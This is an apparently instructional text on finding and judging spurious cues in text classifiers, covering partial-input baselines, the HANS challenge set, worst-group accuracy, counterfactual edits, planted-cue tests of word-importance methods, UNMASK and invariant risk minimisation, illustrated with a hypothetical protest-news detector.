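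## Finding which cues the classifier relies on

A score drop that remains after all these checks means that something the classifier learned in its training context doesn't work in the new one, but it doesn't identify the cue. A tester has to find out which features of the training texts predict the label, and then whether the classifier uses them. Word counts and partial-input baselines can reveal predictive features, but only tests on the trained classifier can show that it uses one.

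### Partial-input baselines

Many of these methods come from research on natural language inference, the task of classifying whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The two best-known datasets are SNLI, whose premises are photo captions, and MNLI, which covers more kinds of writing. For both, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

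Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure in four steps:

1. Choose the part of the input to keep, such as the hypothesis.
2. Cut everything else from the training and test examples.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on what is left.
4. Score it on the cut test set.

A tester then compares the score with the score of a program that always gives the most common answer. For the protest detector, the tester could keep only the place and party names in each article.

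In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave only the hypotheses to a simple classifier that uses single words and word pairs. It reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI, while always choosing the most common answer would get about 35%. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

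| Dataset | Examples | Most common answer | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,000 | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| MNLI | 425,000 | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| SPR | 150,000 | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| FN+ | 150,000 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| JOCI | 30,000 | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| SciTail | 25,000 | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| SICK | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DPR | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

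The hypothesis-only network scored higher than always guessing the most common answer on six datasets. On SPR it also beat the best published system, which had scored 80.6% using the whole input.

To see which words gave the label away, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each word and class:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) × p(class)) ]

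The fraction compares how often the word and the class occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose 34 of every 200 articles in the port city's paper name Dock Square, 30 of those 34 report protests, and 20% of all the paper's articles report protests. The name and the protest label then occur together in 15% of articles. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in 17% × 20%, or 3.4%, so the ratio is 4.4 and its natural logarithm is 1.5. Gururangan and colleagues also added 100 to every raw count, which keeps very rare words from topping the list.

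In SNLI, "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" pointed to contradiction. A worker can contradict almost any activity by writing that the person is asleep, and many of the photos show dogs, which a worker can contradict by writing about a cat. "Animal" and "outdoors" pointed to entailment, probably in part because the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors." as the sample entailment for a premise about two dogs running through a field. Length was also a cue, since about half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral.

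Testers who make such a list shouldn't discard stopwords, the very common words that many text-processing programs remove automatically. The removed words often include "no" and "not", and negation is one of the strongest cues for contradiction.

Replacing the crowd workers with a language model doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on hypotheses written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so different models may produce similar cues.

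### What a baseline's success or failure means

Poliak and colleagues' network failed only on the four smallest datasets. The hypotheses in those datasets may contain few cues, or the network may have had too little data to learn them.

Even with plenty of data, the failure of a baseline that sees only part of the input doesn't prove that a dataset is free of spurious cues. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding a code word to each premise and hypothesis in SNLI. For example, A in the premise with B in the hypothesis meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction, and A with D meant neutral. Each code word occurred with all three labels, so a baseline that saw only one sentence couldn't predict the label from its code word. A classifier that sees both sentences can get every answer right from the code words alone.

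They found a weaker version of this in the real dataset. BERT scored 88.3% on SNLI with the whole input and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. Adding just the last noun of the premise, such as "camera", would help a person little, but it raised BERT's score to 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a successful baseline proves that a cue exists but not that other models use it. Gururangan and colleagues tried to test whether other models do by dividing each test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full-input classifiers scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that full-input classifiers rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis.

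The gap of about 21 points is consistent with that, but the hard examples may also be harder for a person who reads both sentences. A classifier that relied on exactly the same cues as the baseline would have scored zero on the hard set. The full-input classifier scored 72.7%, so it must have been getting a lot of information from the premise.

### Challenge sets

A challenge set tests the trained classifier directly, with examples in which the suspected cue gives the wrong answer. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built one called HANS to test for reliance on word overlap. They suspected that classifiers trained on MNLI predict entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. This rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it also predicts, wrongly, that "The actor was paid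 by the judge" entails it.

Training on MNLI encourages a classifier to learn the rule, because 2,158 training examples support it and only 261 contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise only, so a classifier could keep the rule and handle those examples with a second rule about negation.

HANS covers three versions of the rule:

- Lexical overlap: the premise entails any hypothesis made from its words, as in the example above.
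- Subsequence: the premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- Constituent: the premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

For each version, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the rule works and five where it fails. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in all. They used only verbs that appear in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in MNLI, so unfamiliar verbs shouldn't cause errors.

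A program that always answers "entailment" would score 50% on HANS, so it's important to report scores separately for the half where the rule works and the half where it fails. McCoy and colleagues tested four classifiers, including BERT, and all four were nearly perfect on the first half and mostly below 10% on the second. BERT got 0% on examples that only swap the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

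Crowd workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI, so difficulty may explain part of the classifiers' low overall score, though three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on both halves of HANS (75% and 77%), so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the classifiers' extreme imbalance between the halves. That imbalance is therefore better evidence of the overlap rule than the low overall score is.

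McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 similar examples to the training data, an increase of about 8%. Most of the retrained classifiers did very well on HANS, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. So BERT could learn the distinction, but MNLI had provided too little training signal for it to do so.

A good score after such training can still be misleading. In another experiment, the training data included passive sentences that don't entail the hypothesis but none that do. BERT scored 0% on the missing kind, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means "not entailed", which is another shortcut. HANS scores also vary considerably between training runs of the same model, so a single run is weak evidence. A challenge set built for one cue can't reveal reliance on any other.

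### Worst-group accuracy

Ordinary test data usually contain a few examples in which the cue misleads. To use them, a tester splits the test set by label and cue, and reports the accuracy of the worst group. This is a possible split of the port-city detector's null context:

| | Names Dock Square | Doesn't name it |
|---|---|---|
| Protest articles | 30 of 30 right (100%) | 6 of 10 right (60%) |
| Other articles | 1 of 4 right (25%) | 150 of 156 right (96%) |

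Overall accuracy is still 93.5%, but worst-group accuracy is only 25%. The detector does well when the name and the label agree and much worse when they don't.

The split also helps explain the drop abroad. The detector finds 90% of protests at home, but only 60% of the home protests that don't mention Dock Square. In the foreign newspaper it finds 30%. Losing "Dock Square" could therefore account for about half of the drop. The rest must have another cause, perhaps "Harbour Front" or different words for a strike.

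These figures come from very few articles. The worst group has four, so one more correct answer would raise its accuracy from 25% to 50%. With many groups, the lowest score is also likely to be low partly by chance, so it is best to print each group's size beside its score.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that people have labelled as toxic or not. Each of the 16 groups pairs one label with one of eight identities a comment may mention, such as Muslim or Black. BERT was right on 92.6% of all comments but on only 59.0% of those in its worst group.

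RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with more pretraining, did slightly worse, at 55.7%, but it scored 74.5% on HANS, far ahead of BERT's 52.4%. A model that relies less on word overlap may rely just as much on mentions of identity, so testing for one cue isn't enough to call a model robust.

### Editing individual examples

Natural examples that contain a cue also differ in other ways from those that don't. Comments that mention religion, for instance, may be harder to judge than other comments. Editing only the cue in an example avoids this problem because the rest of the text stays the same.

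To build a contrast set, a person makes a small change to each test example so that the correct label changes. For the port city, "dockers marched through Dock Square to demand higher pay" might become "dockers marched through Dock Square in the summer carnival". If the detector still labels the sentence "protest", it is not using the words that determine the correct label. The paired sentences that Elangovan and colleagues recommend work the same way.

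Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took inference examples that a partial-input baseline had answered correctly and edited the context so that the right label changed but the cue still pointed to the old one. Full-input models used the changed context, overriding strong cues in the rest of the input. This is direct evidence against treating a successful baseline as proof that models ignore the context.

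Other counterfactual edits remove the cue and leave the label unchanged. The tester could replace "Dock Square" with "Mill Lane" in the 30 protest articles that name it, and compare the detector's probability for "protest" before and after. If the average falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the name was adding about 0.30 to the probability. The tester should also replace an unrelated place name in the same articles, to check whether any edit would cause a similar fall.

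*Auditing Failure Attribution* applies this idea to language models that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong. The test moves a cue within the record of the agent's steps but leaves the error in place, so any change in the answer must come from the cue. The test also measures accuracy, because a judge may depend on a cue even if its answers don't follow the cue to its new position. Similarly, a port-city detector could become less reliable when "Dock Square" is removed, even if its new errors include both false positives and false negatives.

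Deleting the suspected word is easier than replacing it, but the resulting text may be unlike anything in the training data. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) gave several language models inference examples with all the nouns removed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose one answer for 87% of the altered MNLI examples, compared with 52% of the intact ones. Measured by plain accuracy, it kept only 22% of its advantage over chance, but it kept 49% after Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for its preference for one answer. A tester relying on plain accuracy would therefore have greatly overestimated how much the missing nouns mattered.

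### Testing word-importance methods with a planted cue

Testers can only edit a cue they already suspect. When they don't suspect one, a common approach is to use a method that scores each word's importance and highlights the highest-scoring words. But these methods can contradict each other. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) reports a film-review sentence in which one method ranked "eastwood" as the most important word and two others ranked it as the least important. Normally nobody can tell which ranking is right, because nobody knows which words the classifier actually used.

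Their solution is to plant a cue and see which methods find it:

1. Choose a kind of cue, such as a single word that determines the label.
2. Copy some examples from a real dataset, insert made-up words and set the label according to the cue. Add these examples to the training data, and also make a test set in which every example contains the cue.
3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another of the same type on the original data.
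4. Check that the first classifier scores close to 100% on the test set with the cue and that the second scores at chance. Otherwise one can't assume that the planted words matter most.
5. Have each method rank the words in every example by importance.
6. Count how many of the top-ranked words are planted ones. For a cue of two words, look at the top two.

The check in the fourth step worked well. The classifiers trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7% on the planted test sets, and the others scored 50%.

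Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of cue. The simplest was a single word. In the second, a word determined the label only if another particular word was also in the text. In the third, two words determined the label by their order. They planted each kind in short film-review sentences, full film reviews and comments labelled for toxicity, and compared four families of methods:

- Gradient methods calculate how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in a word's embedding. This gives a list of numbers for each word, which the tester has to combine into one score.
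- Gradient times input multiplies this list by the embedding itself and adds up the results.
- Integrated gradients average the gradients over many steps between a blank input and the real text.
- LIME hides random words many times and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's answers.

The table shows the published scores averaged over the three datasets. A score of 1 means that the planted words always ranked highest. For integrated gradients, the table uses scores from the blank input that worked best with each network.

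| Classifier | Method | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient (L2) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| BERT | LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| BiLSTM | Gradient (L2) | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| BiLSTM | Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
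| BiLSTM | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| BiLSTM | LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The simple gradient with the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared numbers) was the best of the four methods for BERT but the worst for the BiLSTM. Using the mean of the numbers instead of the L2 norm lowered the gradient's score on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the dataset and cue.

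Methods that found one-word cues did not always find two-word cues. Gradient times input found every planted one-word cue in the BiLSTM, but scored only 0.35 for a word in context in the full film reviews. A score of about 0.5 on a two-word cue can mean that a method reliably finds one of the words but ranks the other far down the list. With the BiLSTM on toxic comments, a tester would have had to read to about the 26th word in the L2 gradient's ranking, on average, to find both words of the context cue.

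A planted cue is probably easier to find than most real ones, because it predicts the label perfectly and nothing else in the planted examples predicts it at all. "Dock Square" predicts protests only most of the time, and words like "marched" predict them too. All the scores also come from a single training run. A tester who wants to highlight words in another model should repeat the protocol with that model. Even then, highlights can't reveal a cue such as length or the overlap between two sentences, because it doesn't depend on any particular word.

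### Automatic discovery

Neighbourhood analysis is one way to look for unsuspected cues. It finds the training examples that the network represents most similarly to a given example. Feng and colleagues applied it to the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", whose correct label was contradiction. Given only the hypothesis, BERT predicted "entailment", and the nearest training examples were about boys who really were crying. When they added the noun "camera", BERT predicted the correct label, and the nearest examples were contradictions in which a child smiles at a camera. BERT had apparently learned that people in front of cameras smile. The method is useful for explaining a single prediction, but someone still has to read the neighbours and guess the pattern.

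UNMASK, by Ravuru and Srivastava, automates the guessing and then tests the guesses on the classifier. For inference, it worked as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that is true or false for any example. This produced 625 patterns.
2. Software merges duplicates, and a second language model checks that the code matches its description. This left 172 patterns.
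3. Statistical tests look for patterns that go with a label. Each pattern has to pass on one part of the data and again on a part held back for this purpose. A scoring formula then selected ten.
4. A screening test uses examples where the pattern is present but the label is not the one it predicts. If the classifier gives the predicted label more often there than on examples without the pattern, the pattern goes forward.
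5. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and the second language model checks the edits. A pattern counts as verified if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the predicted label by more than three percentage points on average, at a significance level of 0.01.

The third step measures the association with an odds ratio, which must be at least 1.5. In the port city, the odds that an article reports a protest are 30 to 4 (7.5) if it names Dock Square and 10 to 156 (0.064) if it doesn't. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 117, so this name would pass easily.

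The table shows five of the ten patterns that UNMASK found in MNLI. The fourth column gives the average change in probability after removing that row's pattern.

| Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Change (points) | Verified for BERT | Verified for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
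| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | No | No |

UNMASK verified nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The ten are less varied than they sound, since three are versions of word overlap and six involve negation or absolute words. Still, for less than ten dollars in language model fees, the system rediscovered the cues that Gururangan, McCoy and their colleagues had found by hand.

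A strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as evidence of this, but it is a poor example. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by almost as much as removing negation did. The result wasn't significant because there were only 27 edited pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava put the chance of detecting an effect of that size at about one in three.

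In Ravuru and Srivastava's test on film reviews, UNMASK found that words such as "terrible" and "superb" strongly predicted the label, but removing them barely changed BERT's answers, and none of the patterns tested passed verification. They count this as a success, because sentiment words are part of what the task measures. However, the edits had to keep each review's sentiment, so an edited review presumably expressed the same opinion in other words. The result may also mean that BERT relies heavily on sentiment words but doesn't depend on these particular ones.

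On CivilComments, removing the patterns had much larger effects. The predicted probability of toxicity fell by 43 to 52 points for patterns that mention religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, and by 67 for insults such as "idiot". When a comment contained several patterns, the edit removed them all together, so these figures are upper limits on the effect of each one. Insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so a verified cue isn't always spurious.

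UNMASK found terms for six of the eight labelled identities without having seen the identity labels. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults. Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to form balanced groups and retrained BERT's last layer on them. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier method that needs identity labels had reached 70.1% in the worst group.

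The quality of the edits limits the method. A person who checked 100 accepted edits found that 94 had kept the correct label. Some of the other six had softened the text, for example by changing "never" to "rarely", which alone could lower the probability of contradiction. A more basic limitation is that every pattern has to fit in a line of code, so UNMASK can't find reliance on topic or editorial style, which are among the most likely reasons for a score drop between newspapers.

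### Do current language models still use the classic cues?

Most of the results so far come from classifiers trained on the dataset in question. A prompted language model may never have learned the habits of SNLI's crowd workers, but its pretraining data may have included SNLI itself.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models on MNLI and on ANLI, a dataset for which annotators tried to write hypotheses that would fool strong models. This should leave fewer easy cues. They removed all nouns and calculated how much of its advantage over chance each model kept:

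R = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) / (normal score − chance)

A RoBERTa model fine-tuned for comparison normally scored 87.8% on MNLI, where chance is 33.3%. On sentences with no nouns, it kept 72% of its advantage over chance, scoring about 73%.

| Model | R on MNLI | R on ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
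| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 43 | 38 |

The evidence suggests that memorised examples don't explain the high figures for MNLI. A search of a collection closely related to the OLMo models' public pretraining data found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round but only 21% of those from MNLI. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed or shuffled words, scores on both datasets fell at least as much for examples whose premises were found as for the others.

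Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also made 368 new examples, mostly from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Some hypotheses imitated MNLI's style and others avoided its known cues. When they removed nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style examples. When they removed function words such as "not", which carry many of the cues, the models kept more of their performance on the examples that avoided the cues.

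So current models can still use the classic cues when they have little else to go on. As with partial-input baselines, this doesn't prove that they follow the cues when they have the whole text. Testing that would take edits like those of Srikanth and Rudinger.

HANS uses complete sentences, but the results I would compare come from older models. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 98.9% where the overlap rule works and 42.3% where it fails. The 42.3% is well above BERT's results in 2019, but the gap between the two scores is still large. The baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS examples, although that answer is correct for only half.

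In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's study, Grok 4.7 kept nearly as much of its performance on ANLI as on MNLI, so it may depend less on the cues that set the two datasets apart. It was the only model in the study that reasons before it answers, but one model isn't enough to show that reasoning caused the difference. Its scores also come from only 400 examples per task and aren't corrected for a preferred answer.

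## Deciding whether a cue is spurious

Knowing that a classifier uses a cue doesn't settle whether it should. Few people would object to a film-review classifier that relies on "excellent", and few would defend one that relies on a director's name, but many cues are harder to judge. Researchers have proposed several criteria, and they disagree even on simple cases such as these two:

- **"Performances" in film reviews.** Chew, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, give a made-up training set in which the word occurs only in positive sentences, such as "The performances were excellent." A classifier trained on it may label "lackluster performances" as positive.
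- **"Not" in natural language inference.** Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", which contradicts it. In crowd-written datasets such as MNLI, "not" predicts that label.

### The statistical criterion

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) hold that no single word should carry any information about the label in a language understanding task. With two equally common classes, half of the texts containing any given word should belong to each. They argue this because meaning comes from how words combine, and negation or sarcasm can reverse the meaning of almost any word. They accept that "amazing" mostly appears in favourable reviews, and that a developer who only wants accurate labels should use this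 pattern. But they see the pattern as a fact about how often people use the word, which a classifier can learn without understanding reviews.

Their test statistic for a word and a label is:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information.

Suppose "performances" occurs 400 times in a balanced set of reviews, 300 of those times in positive reviews. (These counts are invented.) Then p̂ is 0.75, p₀ is 0.5 and the denominator is √(0.25 / 400) = 0.025, so z is 10. For "not", p₀ is 1/3 because there are three labels. If 900 of its 1,800 occurrences are in contradictions, z is 15.

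Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words from SNLI, so they set a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5, to avoid chance findings. Both words exceed it. If 360 of the 400 occurrences of "excellent" were in positive reviews, its z would be 16, so it would exceed the threshold too. By this criterion, "excellent" would also be spurious, with stronger evidence than for "performances".

The statistic also grows with the number of occurrences. A word that occurs 400 times reaches a z of 5 if 62.5% of its occurrences are in positive reviews, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 52.5%. In SNLI, the words with the highest z for "neutral" were "for" and "to", which are very common and only slightly unbalanced. The z-value measures how certain a correlation is, and a tester should read it alongside p̂, which measures how large the correlation is.

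Even slight correlations seem to affect classifiers. Gardner and colleagues tested an SNLI-trained classifier on one-word inputs. The probability it assigned to the associated label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z than for the 50 with the lowest. However, one-word inputs are so unnatural that this is weak evidence about full sentences.

Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove the bias that annotators introduce. Suppose "amazing" would occur equally often with positive and negative labels, but annotators discard a fraction r of the negative examples that contain it. However large the dataset gets, the share of its occurrences that are positive will be 1 / (2 − r), which is two thirds if r is a half.

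Editing existing examples can help remove correlations between words and labels, but Gardner and colleagues calculate that the edits should change the label about half the time. In a set of yes-or-no questions, edits changed the answer 43% of the time for the median word, and most of the correlations disappeared. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited texts had about as many correlations as the originals.

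### The limits of balancing

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) object that a classifier can still learn the wrong thing from a dataset that meets this criterion. Their smallest example has four training texts: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A classifier can still memorise the pairs and then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

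One could balance word pairs too, but then longer phrases would cause the same problem. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would leave the classifier nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky don't know whether a useful middle point exists, though they accept that partial balancing often improves generalisation.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance is desirable, because readers rely on defaults when a text leaves something out. If a story mentions that someone received a gift, most readers assume the person was pleased. The assumption is sometimes wrong, but without it a classifier would have no basis for a prediction when the story gives no other sign. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think developers have good reason to remove.

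Defaults can also produce unjustified confidence. A RoBERTa sentiment classifier labeled a sentence positive with 99.99% confidence, though the writer had said only that, to their "great surprise", a film was different from what they had expected. Schwartz and Stanovsky would prefer classifiers to abstain in such cases or ask for more information.

### The causal criterion

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) instead starts from the idea that a prediction shouldn't change when someone changes a part of the text that has no causal effect on the label. Replacing "performances" with "costumes" in "The performances were excellent" doesn't change the sentiment, so the prediction should stay the same. Replacing "excellent" with "dreadful" reverses the sentiment, and deleting "not" from the hypothesis about the differential removes the contradiction, so only "performances"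 is spurious by this criterion.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses imaginary food reviews to show that the two criteria can conflict in either direction. Half the reviews are about pizza and half are about sushi. The reviewers prefer pizza, so 75% of the pizza reviews are positive. "Pizza" therefore predicts a positive label, even though replacing it with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" wouldn't change the sentiment.

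Suppose that half of the sentences in both positive and negative reviews contain a negation. "Delicious" then occurs as often in negative reviews ("wasn't delicious") as in positive ones, and so does "wasn't". Neither word predicts the label on its own, yet changing either one reverses it. Every word would pass the statistical test only if the data were this evenly balanced, which almost never happens.

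The causal criterion is more useful for explaining a score drop between contexts. As Eisenstein argues, how often people write about something and whether they like it vary more across domains than the meanings of words do. Reviewers in another domain might dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as a complaint. Relying on a non-causal cue won't always lower the score, since the new reviewers may like pizza too.

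Word counts can't show which parts of a text are causal. Someone who knows the task has to decide, though nobody has a full causal model of a language. A sensible compromise is to use the z-statistic to list candidate cues and then judge which are spurious.

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which use edits that should leave the prediction unchanged, from sensitivity tests, which use edits that should reverse it. A tester needs both, because a classifier that always answers "positive" would pass every invariance test.

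### Whether the text causes the label

Readers who vote on whether a review is helpful react to its text, so the text causes the label. When a reviewer writes a negative review because they disliked the film, the label causes the text. Eisenstein notes that one can often see a task either way. The SNLI crowd workers received a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it, whereas the ProtestNews annotators read articles and then labelled them.

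The direction matters because a method designed for one causal structure may not work in another, as *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* warns. Suppose critics prefer serious dramas and also write more about the acting in them, so that 75% of reviews with the word "performances" are positive, compared with 50% of other reviews. A classifier that ignores the word and gets 90% of each class right will label as positive 70% of the reviews with the word and 50% of those without it. Training the classifier to equalize these rates would damage it, even though it was sound. The developer should instead require equal rates between the two groups within each class, which this classifier already has.

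With helpfulness votes, it would be a mistake to require that a classifier predict "helpful" at equal rates within a label class, whether or not the cue is present. Suppose a director's fans vote for any review that names him, and these reviews are on average as well written as the rest. A classifier that uses only the quality of the writing should predict "helpful" equally often whether or not a review names him. But among the reviews that readers voted helpful, those naming the director are worse written on average, because some got their votes from fans. Requiring equal rates among these reviews would force the classifier to overrate the ones that name him.

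Grunenwald and colleagues point out a related problem with methods that look for stable cues. When the label causes the text, a change in class prevalence alone (label shift) changes how strongly a sound cue predicts a class. Suppose the phrase "crowd gathered" appears in 60% of protest articles and 5% of others in each of two countries. If protests make up 22% of articles, as in the Indian set, an article with the phrase has a 77% chance of being about a protest. If they make up 5%, as in the Chinese set, the chance is 39%. The phrase is a sound cue in both countries, but a method that requires stable predictions would penalise it. Giving all training sources the same class proportions avoids this.

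### Irrelevant cues and necessary ones

Joshi and colleagues think that the word "spurious" covers two different kinds of cue, which they separate using two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if one replaced the cue in a text that has both the cue and the label.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the label would appear if one added the cue to a text that has neither.

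Joshi and colleagues define a cue's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. The word "performances" has a low probability of both sufficiency and necessity, so it is spurious and irrelevant. "Not" has a high probability of necessity in many contradictions but a low probability of sufficiency. For example, "The shop is open" contradicts "The shop is closed", but adding "not" to the second sentence produces an entailment. "Not" is therefore spurious by this definition, even though a person needs it to find the right answer. Strictly, almost every word is spurious, since context can change any word's effect. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest accepting cues with a high probability of sufficiency.

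People find this distinction hard to apply. Chew and colleagues asked annotators to check a list of suspected spurious words from film reviews, and the words the annotators confirmed as spurious included "not".

In inference data, the link between "not" and contradiction comes partly from the word's meaning and partly from the crowd workers' habits. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* notes that the correlation doesn't appear in text written under more natural conditions. A good classifier would therefore use the meaning of "not" but ignore the part of the correlation that comes from the workers' habits.

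Some cues are irrelevant in most texts but important in a few, which some researchers call contextual reliability. The title *Titanic* usually has no bearing on whether a review is positive. But in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", an example from Joshi and colleagues, the title is the only sign of the writer's opinion, and a classifier trained to ignore all film titles would miss it.

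The type of cue also determines how to test for it. A tester can replace an irrelevant cue and expect the same answer, but has to keep a necessary cue in place and change the words around it, which may introduce new difficulties. Word overlap is another necessary cue. Joshi and colleagues tested two models on high-overlap examples without entailment. RoBERTa-large was right on 56.2% of those in HANS and 93.6% of those in MNLI, while BERT was right on 12.9% and 82.5%. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, so some errors that look like reliance on overlap may be due to unfamiliar grammar.

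Joshi and colleagues found that removing a necessary cue from a model's internal representation significantly reduced the model's performance, although removing irrelevant cues works.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the training texts, so it keeps any cue that helps on average. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses texts from at least two sources, called environments, and tries to keep only those features for which the same classifier is the best possible one in every environment. Its objective is:

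minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, where w must also minimise Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) in each environment e

Φ turns a text into features, w turns the features into a prediction, and Rₑ is the average error in environment e. This is too hard to solve directly, so developers usually minimise an approximation:

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken with respect to w at w = 1

In this version, Φ produces the classifier's scores and w is a number that multiplies them. If scaling all the scores slightly up or down would reduce the error in some environment, the gradient there isn't zero and the method penalizes the classifier. λ controls the size of the penalty.

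Suppose a word agrees with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another. The word's ideal weight, in log-odds, is 0.85 in the first and 2.20 in the second. No single weight is ideal for both, so the penalty discourages using the word.

Grunenwald and colleagues compared IRM with ordinary training on three tasks, using a frozen DistilBERT and a small trainable layer. For each task, they created a cue by each of their three routes (the label, a common cause or selection). They varied the cue's strength between two training environments and reversed its link to the label in the cross-context set. The table shows accuracy.

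| Task | Origin of the cue | Null context, ordinary | Null context, IRM | Cross-context, ordinary | Cross-context, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review helpfulness | Label | 0.814 | 0.758 | 0.117 | 0.672 |
| Review helpfulness | Common cause | 0.869 | 0.833 | 0.501 | 0.638 |
| Review helpfulness | Selection | 0.843 | 0.788 | 0.544 | 0.721 |
| News topic | Label | 0.810 | 0.769 | 0.417 | 0.798 |
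| News topic | Common cause | 0.862 | 0.745 | 0.244 | 0.699 |
| News topic | Selection | 0.926 | 0.881 | 0.756 | 0.836 |
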